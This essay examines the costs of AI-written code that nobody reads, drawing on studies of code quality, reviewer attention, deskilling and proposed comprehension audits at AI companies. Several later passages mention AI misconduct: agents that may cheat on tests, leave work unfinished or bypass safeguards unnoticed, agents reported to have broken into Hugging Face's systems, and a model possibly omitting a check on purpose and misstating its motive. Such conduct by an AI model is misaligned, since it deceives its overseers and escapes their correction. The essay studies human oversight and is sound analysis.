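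Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in either respect. They measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a program contains any of more than 25 known kinds of awkward code. The estimates were slightly better for code written with AI, especially by developers who used it habitually, but any benefit was small and very uncertain. In the first phase, the median time was about 31 per cent shorter with AI. For these tasks, the time saved apparently led to no disadvantage when someone else took over the code.

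This is stronger evidence than most on the subject. The researchers fixed their design in advance, used experienced people, and randomly assigned the programs they received. But only about half of the participants took part in the second phase, too few to rule out a modest penalty. Many of them took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on participants' estimates of their working time. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Developers using assistants then usually put the code together themselves, so they had probably read more of it than the programmer at the shop read of hers.

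Nobody in the second phase had seen their program before, whether or not AI had helped write it. The experiment therefore tests whether AI leads to worse code, which would be technical debt. It can't detect comprehension debt in the original author, because she didn't take part in the second phase. In the planted-errors experiment, being the author was a large advantage.

Both results can be true, because AI-assisted code may be no harder for a newcomer to change even if the developer who prompted the AI knows it less well than if she had written it. If the shop's programmer resigns next month, her replacement may have to learn the order history from scratch either way, though a programmer who had written it herself could have explained it before leaving. If the current programmer stays and maintains it for five years, her weaker understanding matters more.

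### Speed and complexity in real projects

Studies of real projects can follow code for months, but they usually record only that AI helped write it, not whether anybody read it. They can show what tends to happen after a team adopts AI, which may include the effects of unread code among many others.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file in the project's records. They matched these projects with 1,380 others that used the same programming languages and had been similarly active, but hadn't visibly adopted Cursor. They attributed a change to Cursor only if it went beyond the change in the matched projects.

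In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain had faded after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, they added about 29 per cent more lines, with no clear change in the number of commits (saved sets of changes).

The effects on the code lasted. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30 per cent. Complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by nearly 42 per cent, even when adjusted for the amount of code. A further analysis linked higher complexity and more warnings to fewer new lines in the following month. People who call unread code a debt would expect this pattern, in which early speed leaves behind code that slows the team down.

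The burst may also have occurred because teams adopted Cursor when they were about to start a large piece of work, in which case their output would have jumped and fallen back with any editor. The researchers matched projects on past activity but couldn't match them on plans. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. Adding fewer lines also doesn't necessarily mean that a team is achieving less.

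Complexity would slow down even a team that had read every line, so the rise in complexity is mainly evidence of technical debt. It also matters for comprehension debt because complex code takes longer to understand. If a team leaves its code unread while the code gets more complex, reading it later may take more work than reading it at the start would have.

### Who does the extra work?

AI assistance may make a project's most experienced members less productive, even if the project gains overall. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this effect after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in others,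 such as Java and C#, over the year before the release and the year after.

The least active contributors made 43.5 per cent more commits and opened 17.7 per cent more pull requests. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5 per cent more pull requests but made 19 per cent fewer commits. Contributors also added 2.4 per cent more follow-up commits to their submitted pull requests, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of technical debt.

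This looks like the externality that practitioners complained about, in which one person saves time writing code by leaving more checking to someone else. But the extra reviews can hardly explain the whole fall in experienced developers' own work. A developer who had spent ten hours a week on reviews would need only 39 more minutes for the extra ones if each review took as long as before. Either reviews became much harder or something else also kept these developers from writing code.

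The researchers couldn't see who used Copilot, so they inferred it from the programming language. Their data end in July 2022, when Copilot only suggested short pieces of code as people typed. The follow-up commits are also an awkward measure of the work unread code causes later, because contributors made them before their changes joined the main code. They reflect the work that results when someone reads the code and asks for corrections. A project that merged everything unread would have had fewer follow-up commits and scored better on this measure.

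### Problems that stay in the code

Problems in unread code do little harm if somebody soon removes them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects. Each commit carried explicit traces of one of five AI coding tools. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit to find new problems, then checked whether each problem was still in the latest version of the project.

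About 9 per cent of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems, 89 per cent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it. Another 6 per cent could make the program fail, and 5 per cent were possible security risks.

Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7 per cent were still in the latest version. The share varied little with age. It was 21.3 per cent for problems less than three months old and 22.8 per cent for those more than nine months old, with no steady fall in between. This suggests that people, or their agents, remove most problems early if they remove them at all, so a problem that survives its first few months may stay for a long time.

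The AI tools also removed 439,817 code smells from existing code, about 7,000 more than they introduced, which gives some support to Storey's expectation that AI may reduce technical debt. They did worse on more serious problems, introducing more faults that could make a program fail than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security risks as they fixed.

Liu and colleagues don't compare these results with human-written commits, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about one in seven of the reported problems were false alarms. A problem also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the code around it, even if nobody noticed the problem.

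Automatic checkers also miss a lot. They can detect an unused variable in any program, but they have no rule against showing customer 13's orders to customer 12. The order history could pass all of these checks. Nobody would have counted it as a failure at the company that aimed to double its output, where reverts stayed flat, either.

### Failures blamed on unread code

Some of these problems did break code. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting the contents of web pages, the coding agent Devin changed a function so that it passed on a value called "cache", which the function had never defined. Running this line would cause an error. A maintainer removed the mistake 42 days later. In librealsense, Intel's software for its depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number in a performance test with a named constant but forgot to define it. The test stayed broken for more than three weeks.

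A careful reader could have spotted either mistake, and anyone who ran the affected line would have seen the error. We can still only infer that the code went unread in both cases, because Liu and colleagues don't report how closely anyone reviewed these changes, and people overlook undefined names in human-written code too.

The temporary filename limit in the Bun port is another possible case, since a person might have noticed the comment beside it. But AI reviewers examined that change and missed the mistake, so a human reviewer might have missed it too.

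Wheeler summarises Faros data on the work of thousands of developers. Incidents per pull request tripled, while the share of pull requests merged without review rose sharply. These changes may be connected, but pull requests had also become much larger, and larger changes have more room for mistakes. A better test would compare the incident rates of reviewed and unreviewed pull requests of similar size and risk.

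Faros also found a steep rise in churn, which compares lines deleted with lines added in recently merged code. Developers may be replacing AI-written code that failed, or they may finally have time to tidy up old code and improve code they were never happy with. Faros concedes that its measure can't distinguish these explanations. Wheeler takes this as a sign that the industry lacks the right instruments, and on this point he seems to be right.

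### Can agents pay the debt?

All of these costs would fall if agents could maintain the code that nobody has read. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, one interviewee said that when people on the team can't understand buggy code, they have an AI analyse and fix the bug, then run regression tests to check that everything that used to work still does.

The study's figure of 53.9 per cent effectiveness for this practice comes from a survey of 80 people who build software agents. They rated practices on a five-point scale from "very ineffective" to "essential", and 53.9 per cent rated this one as effective. The study did not count how often agents repaired the code or check whether the repairs lasted.

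The figure is still informative as an opinion. The respondents rated this practice lowest of the 12 in the survey, even though they build agents for a living or have at least made one, and so might be expected to be optimistic. By comparison, 67.1 per cent rated as effective the practice of keeping good specifications and tests so that an agent can regenerate the code when necessary, and 80.8 per cent said the same of enforcing safety limits outside the agent's instructions, for example by restricting what the agent can access.

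According to the study, handing maintenance back to AI "bypassed rather than repaid" the debt. A team that only wants working software may not care about the difference. If an agent can reliably fix whatever goes wrong, the team can go on indefinitely without understanding its code. The writer who called comprehension debt refinanceable suggested something similar.

This gets harder if each repair adds more unread code. One interviewee said that agents tend to add new conditions to large blocks of code instead of reorganising them. Another found the same thousand lines in two places, next to an unused function, and had to understand both versions. An agent that works this way can fix one bug but leave more code for a person to read if it fails to fix the next. One interviewee said that a developer who later wants to reorganise such code has "no way to begin".

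Agents do sometimes fail in this way. In the interviews for the planted-errors experiment, six participants described getting stuck in a loop where they gave an AI an error message, received new code, and got another error. They lost time and understood the problem no better than before. They were describing their general experience with AI, some of which may come from older models. The agents in the Bun port did repair their own code, but conditions there were close to ideal.

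Agents can still change the break-even calculation. If an agent reduces the time someone spends on a missed error to five minutes, a programmer who used AI could search for about four such errors later and still have saved time overall. A single error that takes four hours to fix would take more time than she had saved.

Fixing an error quickly doesn't undo the damage it caused before anyone noticed it. If customer 12 complained about seeing customer 13's purchases, an agent could probably add the missing check and a test for it in a few minutes. The shop would still have to tell customer 13 that customer 12 had seen their orders, and find out how many other customers were affected.

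## Who can correct the work once people stop reading?

When customer 12 complains about seeing a stranger's orders, somebody at the shop has to fix the problem. How well that person needs to understand the code depends on what she is doing at each step and how much of it a machine can do for her.

### The steps of correction

Correcting a fault takes roughly six steps, though people often go back and forth between them.

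| Step | What a person must understand | What a machine could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | What the app should and shouldn't do | Alarms for events that somebody has defined as wrong |
| Find where | Roughly how the parts fit together | A fast search of the code and logs |
| Explain why | Enough to tell a good explanation from a bad one | A likely cause, and a way to test it |
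| Choose a remedy | What the shop owes its customers, and what else the change could affect | A list of options with their likely effects |
| Carry it out | Whether the change does more than she asked for | The new code |
| Confirm that it worked | What would count as fixed | Thousands of test runs |

People are probably needed most for noticing the fault, because an alarm, like a test, catches only what somebody has thought to specify. Choosing a remedy also needs people, though carrying it out needs them least. The choice depends on things that aren't in the code. The shop could withdraw the feature until it understands the fault, or add the missing check and leave the feature running. It would have to weigh how much harm another leak would do against how much customers would mind losing their order history for a week.

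Someone who has never read the code is at the greatest disadvantage when she has to find the fault and explain it. Suppose the agent says that one function lacks a check. That may be true, but the app's list of returned goods may use the same function or a copy of it. Someone who knew the design would think of this, but she has to ask the agent whether anything else is affected and trust its answer. She can log in as customer 12 and ask for customer 13's orders, but that tests only one way to reach them.

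Even if agents diagnosed most faults correctly, the shop would still need someone for the rest, and those are likely to be the hardest.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

Factory operators faced this problem long before software teams did. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate a plant partly because they consider its human operators unreliable. But designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so they leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks. The operator has to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

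An operator who only monitors a machine also gets little practice for taking over. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again. He then has to take over when something is wrong with the plant and the job needs more skill than usual.

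The ability to diagnose faults fades too. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have.

Even a skilled operator needs time to learn what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency may not leave time for that. A programmer called in an emergency to fix code she has never read is worse off, because she has to learn the design as well as what has gone wrong.

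Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Someone can likewise approve AI output without comment and without noticing what it says. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the person can't check them as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

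Bainbridge's essay is short and relies mostly on reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much skill operators lost. Software is also often easier to stop than a plant or an aircraft, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. The shop can withdraw its order history in minutes, then spend a week studying the code. Her argument has more force when a system has to keep running, as a payment system does, or when the damage has already happened.

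She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general ways of solving problems. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. Programmers would have the same difficulty with coding agents that fail less often. She also described how a solution can make a problem worse, and *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies that idea to the usual remedies, including training and written procedures.

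### Measuring the loss

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

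Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, though the data are consistent with a fall of anything from about 2 to 10. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, but these were so rare that the study could easily have missed a change.

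*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. It warned that a comparison of two short periods in one country might reflect the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates unexpectedly fell more at centres where they had been higher to begin with. Chance could produce that pattern, since a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

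A later study in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

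| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed clearly from its rate before. But the figures for the experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so these doctors could have lost some skill. They also did no better with the tool than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning and had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

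Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. Doctors who expect AI to prompt them may search less actively, then recover the habit once they stop using it. This wouldn't reassure a software team much, because nobody plans to take its agents away. Its programmers would be more like the Polish doctors, who used AI on many or most of their working days and had to work without it on the others.

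In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating skill instead of losing it. If a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor can focus more on viewing the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

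### Programmers who stop writing code

Many programmers believe that people who stop writing code get worse at reviewing it. *More code review is bad* (2026) argues that working through someone else's finished code takes a different and more tiring kind of effort than writing it. *You Used to Know Good Code* describes a workplace where AI had made pull requests much larger and one or two engineers handled nearly all the big reviews. The leaders who should have helped had been away from the code so long that "they couldn't tell a sound pattern from a generated one".

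Both are opinions based on experience. The short experiments on understanding support part of the argument, since people knew less about code they hadn't written. But those experiments tested knowledge of a particular program, or of a library that was new to everyone. A programmer could know little about the order history and still be as good as ever at finding faults in unfamiliar code.

A direct test would ask experienced reviewers to find planted errors in code, then repeat the exercise a year later with different code. The argument would be much stronger if reviewers who had stopped writing code got worse and those who had kept writing it didn't. Until somebody runs this test, Bainbridge's point that people forget what they don't use makes the claim plausible, but reviewers who read code carefully every day still use much of what they know.

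Beginners may never acquire the skill. If companies hire fewer junior programmers because agents do the simple work, there will be fewer people to become the experts of the 2030s. But junior employment can also fall for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or earlier overhiring. The effect of AI on beginners who do get hired is also unclear. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better on measures of quality than doctors who trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

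### Records that no longer show who knows what

When something breaks, programmers usually look up who wrote the code to find someone who understands it. Researchers have used the same authorship records to calculate a project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple it. According to a study that Wheeler cites, about two thirds of 133 popular projects had a truck factor of one or two.

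Such measures assume that people understand what they wrote. Wheeler argues that this was reasonable when somebody had to write the code by hand, though programmers always forgot things and pasted in code they didn't understand. When an agent writes the code and a person merges it, the record looks the same whether that person studied every line or none. At the shop, nobody understands the code for the order history, but the record might name the programmer as its author and her colleague as its reviewer, so a manager would conclude that two people know it.

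Wheeler says that giving some entries more weight, such as those with longer reviews, won't repair these measures. He considers a truck factor for AI-generated code meaningless because any record of authorship is now compatible with full understanding or none. This goes too far, since a record can be compatible with both and still make one more likely. The planted-errors experiment suggests that someone who made a program with an AI chat still knows it much better than a stranger does, so it makes sense to ask her first. The record is probably less informative when an agent did nearly all the work and somebody clicked "Accept".

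Wheeler is more convincing when he says that teams should test what people can do. His examples include the abilities Naur described and predicting how a system will respond to an unfamiliar input. Researchers can measure how well people understand small pieces of code, but they can't continuously measure a whole team's understanding of a whole system. People could also learn to pass such tests without understanding much.

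Wheeler predicts that some systems built mostly by AI will have a healthy truck factor even though few people really understand them, and that their teams will take longer to fix unfamiliar failures and need more attempts. He is wrong if the truck factor predicts these problems as well as it used to. Nobody can test this yet because there is no measure of how well people understand a system.

### Unread work at AI companies

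The companies that make coding agents also use them to build the next ones. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. That figure doesn't show how much of the code went unread, since a person may have reviewed all of it. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements suggesting that people at these companies are struggling to keep up. An Anthropic employee described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. These statements come from a few individuals, and Selsam was writing about the risks of AI, so they may not be typical.

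Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work as of August. Anthropic defines this as Claude completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all this without understanding the work.

They worry that researchers who don't know what an agent did won't notice if it left work unfinished, cheated on a test or bypassed a safeguard. Unlike a mistake in an online shop's code, which affects that shop, a mistake in the code that trains a model can end up in the model itself, where it may be impossible to detect. Removing it may mean training the model again. Companies also use new models internally before they release them, so rules that apply only at public release come too late. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output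 could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

Reading everything after an accident may not be practical either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found in an August inquiry that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them all.

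### Fewer comments per line

To see whether reviewers are paying less attention, Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. In early 2024, human reviewers left 3.96 comments on particular lines per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.82 when the pull request showed no sign of AI use and 1.44 when it did. The researchers found a similar fall in the 332 projects that had been active throughout.

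The share of pull requests that received a human review barely changed. It stayed close to 80 per cent for those without signs of AI, and was around 71 per cent in June for those with such signs. For a small group of accounts that each submitted hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the share fell from about half to 20 per cent, or to 44 per cent in the projects that were active throughout. The researchers didn't check whether these accounts used AI.

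A large part of the drop in comments per line comes from larger pull requests. Calculated from the published totals, the average reviewed pull request had about 366 lines in early 2024. By June 2026 it had about 600 lines without signs of AI and 770 with them. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by roughly a quarter in both groups, from about 1.45 to 1.1. If a reviewer makes about one comment however long the change is, comments per line will fall as changes grow. She may still be reading each line less carefully, or the extra lines may be repetitive and need little discussion, particularly as the count includes generated files and files copied from other projects.

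The comparison between the two groups is also weak, because many people use AI without leaving a trace. Bodkin and colleagues could detect it in only 17 per cent of pull requests by the end, so the group without signs of AI must contain plenty of AI-written code. The projects are also public, and the companies' private code, where the risk the researchers describe is greatest, may get more attention or less. The researchers present the decline only as suggestive, but it fits the company-level data, in which comments also did not keep up with the amount of code.

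### Testing people instead of code

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. They then call the team to a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to learn the answers. The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. People may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

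At least one person on the team must be able to explain each important part of the design and the code, and why the team made its main decisions. The team also has to know its results and how it got them. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because researchers in general don't know.

If the team fails the audit, the company must hold back everything that depends on that work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole department would lose its authority to release anything. The auditors don't punish individuals, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

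An invented example shows what an audit might catch. A team has used agents to build most of a system that runs experiments and passes the best resulting model to other teams. Tests pass, and people have reviewed every pull request. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early. The team's leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

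In a second invented example, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and keeps the better-looking outcome, though he can't justify excluding the first run. He still passes the audit because he understands what he did, and the auditors only advise more rigour. This kind of audit therefore does little to show whether the work is good.

Auditors could examine only a sample. Suppose a company finishes 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and nobody understands 100 of them. If auditors checked 22 pieces at random, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100, and would probably find about two. That could warn the company that it has a problem, but the other 98 or so would go ahead unless the warning changed how people work.

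Nobody has tried any of this yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months and require around 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors and give them access. They acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. A competitive company might also weaken the audits to move faster. If a trial found no gaps, that could mean that everyone understood their work or that the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

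### Can the system explain itself?

People who, like antirez, would rather question an agent than read its code can reply that nobody needs to keep this knowledge in their head. Programmers' skill would then shift from reading code to judging how software behaves, much as van de Sande and colleagues expect doctors' attention to shift. This is plausible for several of the steps, since noticing a fault, choosing a remedy and confirming that it worked already depend more on knowing what the software is for than on knowing its code.

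Bainbridge considered the advice a computer could give an operator, including the cause of a problem, its importance, the possible responses and how to carry them out. She thought people who follow such advice act more slowly than people who can work out what to do, and get no practice in thinking for themselves. If so, an explanation could help programmers with today's fault without preparing them any better to judge the next one.

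She can test some of the claims in the agent's explanation by trying out the app. But if the agent says that no other part of the app has the same fault, a few trials won't establish that. She needs a separate search, preferably not by another copy of the same model.

She also needs some evidence that hasn't passed through the agent. Bainbridge endorsed a proposal that plants wire the most important instruments directly to the display and use the computer only for detail. The nearest equivalent at the shop would be a log of who requested which orders, kept where the agent can't change it. An agent's summary of that log is useful as long as somebody can open the log and check a few entries against it.

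Explanations of motive are the hardest to verify. The agent might say that it left out the check because the request didn't mention one. That is plausible, but nothing about the running app would show whether it was true. The programmer can repair the feature without knowing the motive, but an AI company that wants to find out whether its model left something out on purpose needs to know it. The model's own answer is poor evidence unless records that the model couldn't alter support it.
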